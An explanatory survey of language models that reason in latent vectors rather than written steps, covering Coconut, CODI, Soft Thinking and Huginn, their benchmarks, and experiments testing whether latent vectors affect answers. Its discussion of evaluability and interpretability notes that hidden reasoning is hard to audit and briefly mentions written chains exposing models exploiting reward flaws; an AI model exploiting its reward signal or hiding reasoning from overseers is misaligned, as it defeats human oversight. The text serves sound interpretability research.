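# Evaluating, controlling and interpreting models that reason in latent space

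## How a language model can reason without writing words

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in vectors of numbers, without writing the steps down. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps before answering, often in thousands of words that a person can read. A model that reasons in latent space instead passes vectors back into itself repeatedly and writes only the answer as text.

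Researchers best understand the designs of small research models from 2024 and 2025. Latent reasoning drew wider attention in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still treated the model's looped architecture and hidden reasoning as rumours. Large and small models pose the same practical difficulty. A reader can check written steps for mistakes, but when a model passes vectors instead, the reader needs special methods to check anything except the answer.

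### Layers, hidden states and one word at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each word of the text so far, the word's embedding, and a stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer lets every position draw on the positions before it and puts out one new vector per position. That vector is the position's hidden state at that layer. At the top of the stack, an output layer turns the hidden state of the last position into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this as

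$$H_t = \text{Transformer}([e(x_1), \dots, e(x_t)]), \qquad P(x_{t+1}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of word $x$, $H_t$ holds the top-layer hidden states of all positions so far, $h_t$ is the one at position $t$, $W$ is the weight matrix of the output layer, and softmax is the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks one word from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the stack again.

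The model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces the next word. At each layer, later positions can still use the hidden states of earlier positions, but only the chosen word is fed back into the first layer.

### What written steps do for a model

One of the test sets described below includes this problem: A company has 600 employees; 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus. How many got neither? The worked solution has four steps: 180 employees got a promotion, 60 got a bonus, that makes 240 in all, and 360 are left. A model that answers immediately has to complete all four steps before it writes its first word.

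Writing a chain of thought gives the model a working memory, because the numbers 180 and 60 stay in the text and later positions can look them up. It also allows more serial computation, because each written result goes back in at the bottom of the stack. The sum can then start from a finished 180 and the subtraction from a finished 240. Theorists call this an increase in the network's "effective depth", since a chain of $n$ written words lets one computation run through the stack up to $n$ times. Both Hao and colleagues and Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, take this point from earlier work.

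However, a model must run a full pass to write each word, and many of the words aren't part of the reasoning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Language*, give examples such as "so" and "the", which are needed for grammar but not for the calculation. Hao and colleagues add that a model uses nearly as much computation on each of these words as on each of the few that require difficult planning.

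The other complaint is that written reasoning carries too little information from one step to the next. At every step the model has to reduce its state to one token, which *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes as a narrow explicit channel. Huginn, a looped model described below, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so the choice of one token carries at most 16 bits. Its hidden state at one position has 5,280 numbers, which could hold far more, but these figures don't show how much of that extra capacity a trained model uses.

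Papers in this field also commonly cite brain scans in which the language regions stay largely inactive while people reason. The scans are reasonable motivation for the research, but they are weak evidence about a network trained to predict text.

### Three ways to pass a vector instead of a word

Coconut, the model of Hao and colleagues (the name is short for "chain of continuous thought"), makes the smallest change to the ordinary procedure. A special marker after the question opens a latent mode. In that mode the model picks no word. The top-layer hidden state becomes the next input directly, in the place where a word's embedding would go. If the marker sits at position $i$, the input sequence at a later position $t$ is

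$$[e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}]$$

and a second marker returns the model to normal writing. Each of the $h$ terms after $e(x_i)$ is a latent vector. Hao and colleagues tried training a classifier to decide when to leave latent mode, found that a constant number of vectors worked about as well, and used the constant. An easy question therefore gets as many latent steps as a hard one. They also claim that one latent vector can hold several candidate next steps at once, so that the model searches them in parallel. Latent mode involves no word probabilities, but nothing stops an observer from computing $\text{softmax}(W h_t)$ anyway to see which words a vector lies close to. This is vocabulary projection, or the logit lens, and it is the most common tool for reading these models.

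CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop, but a small two-layer network and a normalisation step adjust each hidden state before it goes back into the model.

The adjustment matters because a hidden state comes out of the model's last layer and is fed back into the first, which expects embeddings. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch is worse in larger models. Models under about 7 billion parameters typically share one set of weights between the embedding table and the output layer, which keeps hidden states and embeddings aligned. Larger models typically don't, and Zhang and colleagues consider the mismatch hard to repair even with extensive retraining. The experiments on Coconut and CODI don't test this because they mostly use GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and a Llama model of about 1 billion, though *Dynamics Within Latent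 Chain-of-Thought* (2026) went up to a Qwen model of 4 billion.

Soft Thinking, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gets around the mismatch by staying among the embeddings. At each reasoning step the model computes its usual probabilities $p$ over the vocabulary $V$. The next input is then the average of all word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\tilde{e}_{\text{next}} = \sum_{k=1}^{|V|} p[k]\, e(k)$$

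If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "subtract" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "subtract". If it gives one word all the probability, the next input is that word's embedding, as in ordinary writing. In practice, Zhang and colleagues first drop the unlikely words and rescale the remaining probabilities. Reasoning ends when the most probable word is the end-of-thinking marker, and the model then writes its answer in normal text. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), a later analysis of the method, calls the distribution a "soft token" and the weighted average of embeddings a "soft input".

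Soft Thinking needs no training, so Zhang and colleagues could try it on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters. On the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, it raised average accuracy over four mathematics and science tests from 83.84% to 86.32% and cut the average output length from 6,472 tokens to 5,719. Part of that gain doesn't come from mixing, because always taking the most probable word instead of sampling already gave 84.68% at 5,967 tokens. On another 32-billion-parameter model, the same rule lowered accuracy from 81.32% to 77.68%, while Soft Thinking raised it to 83.03%. So mixing seems to help, but only a little.

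Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why it should help. The true probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is an average over every next word $w$ the model might write, and they replace that average of outcomes with the outcome of one averaged word. In symbols, with $\mathbb{E}$ for an average weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[P(y \mid x, w)\big] \approx P\big(y \mid x, \mathbb{E}[w]\big)$$

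This approximation would be exact if the model responded linearly to its input, but it doesn't. The approximation should be least accurate when the candidate words lead to very different continuations, which is also when keeping several options open would be most useful.

Huginn leaves the sequence of inputs alone and repeats layers instead. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, split the stack into a prelude $P$, which takes in the text $x$, a recurrent block $R$, and a coda $C$, which produces the word probabilities. Before each word the model runs

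$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state $s_0$ starts as random noise, and the block refines it $r$ times. The processed text $e$ goes into every round, because otherwise the result would depend only on the starting state. The prelude and the coda have two layers each and the block has four, so the effective depth is $2 + 4r + 2$. With $r = 32$, the eight physical layers give an effective depth of 132.

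Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens of ordinary text. They chose the number of loops at random for each training step, with a mean of 32, so that the model would still work with more or fewer loops later. Scores on reasoning tests improved with extra loops, up to the point where the model used about as much compute as a 50-billion-parameter model, though this doesn't mean it performed as well as one. Scores on questions that need little reasoning stopped improving after fewer loops than scores on grade-school arithmetic did.

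Dilgren and Wiegreffe call Coconut and CODI "width-based" and looped models "depth-based". Coconut adds positions to the sequence, which later positions can attend to, while Huginn, a looped model, adds layers without lengthening the text. Coconut still generates its vectors one at a time, each with its own pass through the model, so the saving comes from using fewer vectors than written reasoning would use tokens. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop is another full pass through the shared block and that, in standard implementations, the memory for stored intermediate values grows in proportion to the number of loops.

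### How Coconut and CODI learn to use latent vectors

A model trained only on ordinary text has never received its own hidden state as an input, so Coconut and CODI require special training, which uses written solutions. Huginn learns to use its loops during pretraining, and Soft Thinking works with an unmodified model.

Coconut's training removes the written steps in stages. The model first trains on complete worked solutions. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ latent vectors replace the first $k$ written steps, where $c$ is the number of vectors per step. On arithmetic, Hao and colleagues set $c = 2$ and ran three stages, then added a last stage that kept the six vectors and deleted any remaining reasoning text before the answer. On the logic tests, they used one vector per step and six stages. Training is slow because a stage with $n$ latent vectors needs $n + 1$ sequential passes through the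 model.

The training procedure scores the model only on the remaining written steps and the answer, ignoring the positions of the question and the latent vectors. Hao and colleagues stress that this rewards whatever helps to predict the later text, rather than pushing a vector to compress the step it replaced. They see this as an opportunity for the model to find better representations than words. It also makes the reasoning harder to check later, because no vector has an assigned content to check it against.

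The stages are essential. GPT-2 reached 34.1% accuracy on grade-school arithmetic with the full procedure. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained on six latent vectors from the start, accuracy was 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model with no reasoning steps. On this evidence, questions and answers alone don't teach a model Coconut's type of latent reasoning, and it has to train on written reasoning first.

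Shen and colleagues blame the stages for Coconut's remaining gap to written reasoning. A model that forgets something at one stage carries the error into the next. CODI therefore trains in one go, with one network in two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six latent vectors and then the answer. The total loss (the quantity that training drives down) is a weighted sum:

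$$L = \alpha L_{\text{write}} + \beta L_{\text{latent}} + \gamma L_{\text{align}}, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \text{sg}[h^l_{\text{teacher}}] - h^l_{\text{student}} \right|$$

The first term scores the teacher's written solutions, and the second scores the student's answers. The last term compares their hidden states at each of the $M$ layers, but only at the colon in "The answer is:", right before the answer. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the teacher's state fixed, so this term trains only the student to match the teacher. Shen and colleagues chose this position because a written chain of thought shifts the hidden state there, and they want the student to reproduce the shift without the chain. They also delete the last written step from the teacher's solutions. Otherwise, the teacher could copy the result from that step to the colon, and its hidden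 state would encode the number without the reasoning.

CODI clearly improved on Coconut. With GPT-2 on grade-school arithmetic, it reached 43.7%, against 44.1% for the same model with written steps. But the alignment constrains only the state after the reasoning ends, so the six vectors before it are as unconstrained as Coconut's. Experiments are needed to find out whether the third vector, for example, holds an intermediate result, because no part of the loss requires it to.

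### The test problems

Three sets of problems recur in this research. Each problem comes with a known correct sequence of steps, called a gold trace.

GSM8k-Aug consists of grade-school word problems like the one about the 600 employees. It extends an older set, GSM8k, to about 385,000 training examples generated with GPT-4, and has 1,319 test problems. Its gold traces have one to eight steps and contain only equations. A variant keeps the explanatory language, and GPT-2 does worse on it with either kind of reasoning, scoring 34.8% with written steps and 35.3% with CODI.

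PrOntoQA and ProsQA test logic with invented words, so a model can't rely on facts about the world. A PrOntoQA problem lists a few dozen statements such as "Each vumpus is a brimpus" and asks whether a claim about some individual is true or false. In one problem, Max is a vumpus, and five more links show that Max is not wooden. Hao and colleagues built ProsQA because they found PrOntoQA too easy a test of search. The facts in ProsQA form a graph with more paths that don't lead to the answer, and the solution takes three to six steps. For example, Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus, and every wumpus is a zhorpus, so Tom is a zhorpus. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replications confirmed that PrOntoQA is too easy. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 99.8% on it while answering immediately, so reasoning of any kind could hardly improve the score.

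### Accuracy and length compared with written steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe retrained both designs, along with a model that writes its steps and one that answers immediately. The token counts include latent vectors, markers and the answer.

| Method | GSM8k-Aug, Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy | Tokens | ProsQA, GPT-2 Small: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.1% | 4.2 | 76.0% | 9.5 |
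| Written steps | 59.4% | 29.7 | 74.2% | 51.6 |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 10.2 | 98.0% | 15.5 |
| CODI | 56.0% | 13.2 | 81.6% | 18.2 |

Written reasoning is the most accurate method on arithmetic. CODI scores within 3.4 points of it using fewer than half the tokens, a tradeoff many developers would accept. Coconut is barely more accurate than answering immediately. The replication may understate Coconut's accuracy, since an earlier paper reported 45.3% with this Llama model, but even that figure is 14 points below written reasoning.

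Coconut's large lead on ProsQA may overstate the benefit of latent reasoning. With GPT-2, written steps did slightly worse than no steps at all, which suggests that the model is bad at writing out these proofs. With the Llama model, written steps reach 95.2% and Coconut 97.6%, so most of the gap is gone. Coconut's GPT-2 model also made 50 passes over the training data, against 25 for the model that writes its steps, so we can't tell from the table how much of the lead comes from the latent vectors and how much from the extra training.

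Looped models also have trouble with arithmetic. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that Huginn scored significantly lower on GSM8k when its written reasoning was suppressed, and that adding loops did not make up the difference. Token counts are a poor measure of how much computation such a model uses, since Huginn at 32 loops runs 132 layers to produce one word.

So speed is the main argument for latent reasoning in these small models. Shen and colleagues found that CODI was about 2.7 times as fast as reasoning in written equations and 5.9 times as fast as reasoning in full sentences.

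### Three problems: evaluability, controllability, interpretability

Yu and colleagues argue that hidden states are attractive for reasoning because they are continuous, compact and flexible, but that these properties also make them hard to inspect, assess and govern. They divide this difficulty into three parts. All three can be illustrated with a CODI model that answers the employee problem by producing six latent vectors and then a number.

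Evaluability is whether anyone can tell that an intermediate computation is correct, complete or even relevant. Yu and colleagues say that researchers often can't distinguish structured reasoning from representations that merely correlate with the right output, so they grade final answers or have the reasoning put into words afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem. For example, if the model answers 360, the grader can't tell whether it worked out 180 and 60 on the way or used a shortcut that happens to work on problems of this form.

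Controllability means getting the model to reason as someone intends. Changing a hidden state changes the model's behaviour, sometimes very precisely. According to Yu and colleagues, it is harder to express a high-level intention in a form that a machine can act on, that is precise enough, and that the person giving the instruction can still understand. For example, an engineer who wants the model to double-check its percentages before adding them can increase the number of latent vectors from six to twelve, but has no vector that means "check the percentages".

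Interpretability concerns what the states represent and how they lead to the answer. Hidden states mix information across many dimensions, so a single dimension rarely matches a stable concept. Yu and colleagues worry about the difficulty of tracing where an error first arises. They call this an institutional problem as well as a scientific one, because a system that nobody can audit is hard to hold to account. For example, if the model answers 420, the result of subtracting the promotions but forgetting the bonuses, one can't tell just by looking at the six vectors whether it never computed the 60 or computed it and failed to use it.

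A written chain of thought is not always faithful, meaning that it may not match the computation that produced the answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite several studies showing this. But they also point out that written chains have helped people catch models exploiting flaws in their reward signal. In the employee problem, a reader could at least see that a written chain ending in 420 was missing the line about bonuses.

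## Testing whether latent steps affect the answer

A latent vector can mislead a reader if the answer doesn't depend on it. Suppose a CODI model answers 360 to the employee problem, and vocabulary projection shows the number 60 in its third vector, which looks like the bonus calculation. If the model still answers 360 after someone deletes that vector, it didn't need the 60, and an explanation based on that number may not describe how the model reached its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore recommend checking that a model needs its latent vectors on a given task before studying what the vectors contain. They reached this view after testing a well-known claim about Coconut.

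### The claim that Coconut searches in parallel

Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut solves ProsQA by something like a breadth-first search. The average ProsQA graph has 23 nodes (people and invented categories) and 36 links. Each question names one person and two categories, and the links lead from the person to only one of those categories. A breadth-first search examines every category one link away, then every category two links away, and so on. Written reasoning must name one category at a time. When Hao and colleagues' text model started down a dead end, it often invented a missing link or finished on the wrong category. They argue that a latent vector can keep several branches open.

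To look for this, they interrupted the latent reasoning and made the model continue in words. They used each category's probability of being the next word to estimate how highly the model rated that category. In one problem, Alex belongs to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one latent vector, lempus was the most probable, at only 0.33. After two vectors, the model gave 0.87 to rorpus, a child of grimpus. If the model had committed to its best guess at every step, it would have continued from lempus instead.

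Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern across the test set. Probability was spread more evenly among the three most probable categories after the first vector than after the second, which they interpret as broad exploration followed by narrowing. The model's estimates were also more accurate for categories close to the ends of the graph, where there is little left to explore. They think this is why delaying a decision helps.

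This evidence shows that the model spreads its probability over several next steps, but not that it needs the latent vectors to find the answer. Hao and colleagues' own control experiments gave reason to doubt that it does. They trained one model through the same stages but inserted nothing in place of the deleted written steps. For another, they replaced the steps with "pause" tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute in but don't feed its hidden states back.

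| Training | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, with latent vectors | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same stages, with pause tokens | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same stages, with nothing inserted | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Questions and answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |

On ProsQA, staged training produces almost all of the gain without any latent vectors. iCoT, a related method that gradually deletes the written steps and adds no vectors, scored 98.2%. On arithmetic, latent vectors score 10 points higher than pause tokens. Hao and colleagues say that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic tests, which is hard to reconcile with the model solving them through an elaborate latent search.

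*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses the pause-token variant, which can't feed its hidden states back, to test claims that this feedback causes the patterns seen in Coconut. If the variant shows the same patterns, they aren't enough evidence that the feedback causes them.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the answer depends on the latent vectors by cutting latent reasoning short. They inserted the marker that ends it after zero to five vectors instead of the usual six, and compared the answer the model then gave with its normal one.

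Dilgren and Wiegreffe used two measures. The first match is the smallest number of vectors at which the forced answer agrees with the model's normal answer. The stable match is the smallest number from which the answer no longer changes. If a model answers 420, 360, 420, 420, 360, 360 and 360 after zero to six vectors, its first match is at one vector and its stable match is at four. Both measures compare the forced answer with the model's normal answer rather than the correct one, so a wrong answer that never changes also counts as an early match. For models that write their reasoning, they removed whole written steps.

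The table gives the average stable match as a share of the full reasoning.

| Model | GSM8k-Aug | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written steps | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama, written steps | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama, Coconut | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama, CODI | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the two logic tests, the text models needed 47 to 98% of their reasoning, while the latent models needed almost none. On arithmetic, all the latent models needed some of their vectors, although Coconut with Llama reached its final answer after little more than one of its six vectors on average.

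The model's confidence could change even when its answer didn't, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tracked the probability of the final answer. On the logic tests, this probability averaged close to 1 however many vectors the model had, but on arithmetic it rose with more vectors.

Larger models that reason in text also produce many tokens they don't need. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) collected trial answers from five such models as they reasoned and found that 41–52% of their reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. But the models still needed roughly half of their reasoning.

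### Replacing the vectors

Stopping early leaves the model with fewer positions to compute in, which could itself change the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore ran another test that kept all six positions. They replaced each latent vector with the average vector for its position across the validation problems, which removed any information specific to the problem being solved. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points on the logic tests but fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on GSM8k-Aug.

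The drops on arithmetic probably overstate how much information the vectors carry. Coconut with GPT-2 fell from 33.1% to about 7%, well below the 16.8% of a model trained to answer immediately. If substituting the average vectors had only removed information, we might expect the model to fall to roughly that level. The average vectors seem to have also pushed it toward wrong answers.

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) explains that if even one uninformative replacement for a model's latent vectors leaves accuracy intact, the model didn't need the original vectors to reach that accuracy. The paper found such a replacement for each of four models that reason about images in latent vectors. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model needed the original vectors, because a replacement can also lower accuracy by giving the model an input unlike any in its training.

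In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), which studied a model that switches between text and latent steps, accuracy depended heavily on what replaced the latent state. The test used only problems that the model had solved using latent reasoning, so accuracy started at 100%. Setting the latent state to zero reduced accuracy to 33.3%, skipping the latent step reduced it to 81.0%, and replacing the state with a random vector of the same length reduced it to 90.5%. The paper concludes that the latent step does important computation. The step does seem to help, but a random vector did less damage than skipping the step, so much of the benefit may come from having an extra step rather than from the information in the latent state.

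*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) offers better evidence that the vectors matter. Removing the early vectors sharply lowered performance, and the answer changed less often when more of them were kept. This gradual effect is harder to attribute to one unusual input, and it is consistent with what Dilgren and Wiegreffe found on arithmetic.

### Training one model to answer in three ways

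If Coconut hardly uses its vectors, something else must explain its 22-point lead on ProsQA over the GPT-2 model that answers immediately. The obvious candidate is Coconut's training on written solutions, which the direct-answer model doesn't get.

To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, write its steps first, or produce latent vectors first. Each model learned all three modes from the same problems, with a separate loss term for each. Marker tokens after the question select the mode. The modes therefore share weights and training data, and differ only in the reasoning before the answer.

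| Test set | Model | Direct | Latent | Written | Latent minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% | 0.0 |
| ProsQA | Coconut, Llama | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.0 |
| ProsQA | CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.6% | +0.2 |
| ProsQA | CODI, Llama | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% | −0.4 |
| GSM8k-Aug | Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% | −0.3 |
| GSM8k-Aug | Coconut, Llama | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% | +0.9 |
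| GSM8k-Aug | CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% | +5.9 |
| GSM8k-Aug | CODI, Llama | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% | −2.4 |

The advantage on ProsQA disappears. Direct and latent answers score within 0.4 points of each other in all four models, and within 0.3 points on PrOntoQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that latent models "likely" owe their lead on these tests to their training, not to extra computation before the answer. I think "likely" is about right, and the ProsQA evidence is strong.

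On GSM8k-Aug, latent mode gives little or no gain over a direct answer, yet early stopping shows that the separately trained latent models clearly depend on their vectors for the same problems. These results are compatible because early stopping tests whether a particular model depends on its vectors, while the three-mode comparison tests whether the vectors give it an advantage over answering directly. A model that has learned to do part of a calculation in its vectors will fail without them, even if it could have learned to do the same calculation another way.

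The three-mode models are also worse at latent reasoning than models trained only for it. CODI with Llama scores 33.7% in latent mode, against 56.0% for the latent-only model, and Coconut with GPT-2 scores 22.1%, against 33.1%. Learning three modes at once seems to have hurt the latent one, so the small gaps aren't evidence that latent vectors are useless for arithmetic.

The result also varies between studies. For CODI with Llama, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, who devised this control, found that latent mode scored 4.9 points higher than direct answers, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that it scored 2.4 points lower. Both figures are far from the 24.7-point gap that Shen and colleagues reported between separately trained models.

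### Where Coconut's answer comes from on ProsQA

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. "Superposition" here means that one hidden state represents several candidate next steps at once, as the parallel-search claim requires. Their trained Coconut model answered 96.6% of ProsQA problems correctly when given only the question, with no latent vectors, and 99.0% with six vectors. Their text model scored 85.3%.

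Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then projected the hidden states onto the vocabulary and compared the probabilities of the categories in each problem. In the text model, the correct next category was the most probable in the early steps and the final answer became the most probable only at the end, as expected from step-by-step reasoning. In Coconut, the final answer was the most probable from the start. They infer that Coconut works out the answer while processing the question and then copies it from one latent vector to the next. They suggest that the copying may strengthen an answer that was weak at first, which could explain the last 2.4 points.

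This seems to conflict with the spread of probabilities that Hao and colleagues saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the difference to how Hao and colleagues questioned the model. Coconut learned in its earlier training stages to continue a partly latent solution in words, so it can list plausible next steps when forced to, but it may not need them when it only has to give the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also report that the most probable category after the first latent vectors, which Hao and colleagues don't name in their plots, is the model's final answer. The narrowing would then reflect growing confidence in an answer the model already had.

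Models may not need to search on PrOntoQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every problem can be solved by repeatedly moving to the category with the most outgoing links, which is also the one mentioned most often in the text. In the example about Max, vumpus has two outgoing links and lorpus has one, so a model using this trick would choose vumpus. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't show that the models use it, but training on this dataset wouldn't discourage it.

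*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed GPT-2 through Coconut's training to see when its answers stop depending on its reasoning. For problems of a given length, this happened at the stage that removed the last written step, or one stage earlier. For a model that writes its steps, the measure of this dependence stayed near 0.7 throughout training. A plausible explanation is that the latent vectors are useful while the model still has to write a later step, but not once it has to predict only the answer.

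### Latent models that do search

The parallel-search idea holds for some models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-symbol vocabulary. They trained the models to predict the first node on the path after one latent vector, the second after two, and so on. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its latent vectors and 13.8% without them. Its vectors gave most of the probability to the correct next node but left a good deal on the alternatives, as expected from superposition.

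The effect faded as the models got deeper. With four layers, the scores were 96.2% with vectors and 16.0% without, and with eight layers they were 80.7% and 62.8%. With twelve layers, they were 61.6% and 63.0%, so the vectors made no useful difference. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that a model with too much capacity tends to find a shortcut. The shortcut works poorly here, since the twelve-layer model did much worse overall than the two-layer one.

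*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) gives stronger support for the search claim. It compared five GPT-like models on an extended version of ProsQA. The models that answered directly, wrote their steps or used pause tokens did well on problems like those in training but poorly on longer ones. They relied on shortcuts in the local structure of the graph. The two latent models, which received no worked solutions, also solved longer problems. They developed a "soft" forward search, in which each latent step extends the set of nodes the model can reach.

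Some latent models learn to search in parallel, but there is little evidence that Coconut does so when it starts from a pretrained GPT-2 and learns from written proofs. The five models differed on the longer problems but scored similarly on familiar ones, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the difference.

There is also little evidence of superposition in Soft Thinking. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced individual averaged embeddings with the embedding of the single most probable word and compared the hidden states that followed. In QwQ-32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.996 (1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction). The averages contained little mixture even before the replacement. Their weights had a mean entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a 95-to-5 split between two words. When several words did have similar weights, they were often punctuation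 marks or prepositions rather than competing ways to solve the problem.

### Swapping vectors between questions

Another way to test whether latent vectors matter is to swap in vectors from a different question. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, using either written steps or five latent vectors. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and randomly swapped the reasoning between questions.

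| Model | Written: normal | Written: swapped | Latent: normal | Latent: swapped | Answers changed (written / latent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

Swapping the written steps lowered the models' scores by 19 to 50 points, compared with at most 3.4 points for swapping the latent vectors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that the answers come mainly from the base model. They also tried to change the models' persona by editing the vectors, with little success.

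The swap shows that these models rely very little on their latent vectors, but I don't think MMLU is a fair test of latent reasoning in general. The models learned to produce the vectors on true-or-false puzzles about invented creatures, and the early-stopping results show that such vectors are barely needed even there. That training wouldn't teach a model to store useful information about law or chemistry in them. Many MMLU questions also mainly require knowledge, which a model can often retrieve without intermediate steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues don't report scores for direct answers, so we can't tell whether the vectors helped on MMLU before they were swapped.

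The comparison with text is also uneven, because written reasoning often ends by naming an option, while a latent vector may never have contained anything that explicit. A swapped chain can end with B when the right answer is D. With four options, a model that chose whichever option the chain named would be right about a quarter of the time, which is close to the swapped scores of LLaMA 2 and Falcon.

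The change in accuracy also understates the effect of the vectors. Falcon changed 23.1% of its answers when it received the wrong vectors, but its accuracy fell by only 3.4 points. Some changes must have turned wrong answers into right ones. So the vectors had some influence on the answers, even if it had little to do with solving the question.

### Do latent vectors encourage shortcuts?

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut learns misleading patterns in its training data. They trained LLaMA 3 8B on a version of MMLU in which about 75% of the correct answers were option C, then tested it on questions with evenly distributed answers. Accuracy fell slightly, but the model chose C in about 70% of its mistakes, compared with about 30% after training on the original data.

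The other experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Each training question came after a passage full of information related to the correct answer, but the passage didn't state the answer. The trained model scored almost 100% when the test questions came with such a passage, 13% without one, and nearly 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

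These effects are large, but the experiment doesn't show that latent vectors caused them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues don't report the same experiment for models trained to write their steps or answer directly, and those models might learn to favour C just as readily. They point out that on HotpotQA the errors caused by the passages rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% from the second round, which introduced latent vectors. But by then the model had also seen the misleading passages twice. Zhang, Tang and colleagues call their explanation for the shortcuts largely speculative.

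### What it means when the answer doesn't change

If a model gives the same answer without its latent vectors, it may not be using them. Or it may use them but have another way to get the same answer from the question, which makes the vectors redundant. In either case, the reason may be that the task is so easy for the trained model that it needs no intermediate steps.

Training the same model to answer directly is the best way to check whether a task is too easy. On ProsQA, answering directly worked as well as latent reasoning, so ProsQA can't show much about the benefits of latent reasoning, whatever the latent vectors contain. A harder version of the task is more informative, as *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* showed by using longer graphs.

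Removing latent vectors leaves the answer unchanged whether they are unused or redundant. A more precise swap can distinguish the two cases. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) pairs each question with a "twin" that has a different answer, gives the model the twin's latent reasoning, and counts how often the model then gives the twin's answer.

For the employee problem, a twin could raise the share of employees with a bonus from 10% to 20%, which changes the answer from 360 to 300. Suppose the model answers 360 both with its own vectors and with none. If it answers 300 with the twin's vectors, those vectors carry information the model can use, and its own were redundant. If it still answers 360, it is probably not using the twin's vectors. This test is more informative than a random swap because the model must give a specific new answer, which it won't do if foreign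 vectors merely disrupt its reasoning.

The test can still miss vectors that affect the answer. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* notes that harder twins often produce incorrect latent reasoning, and a model that uses incorrect vectors won't reach the twin's correct answer. So it makes sense to check first that the model can solve the twin on its own.

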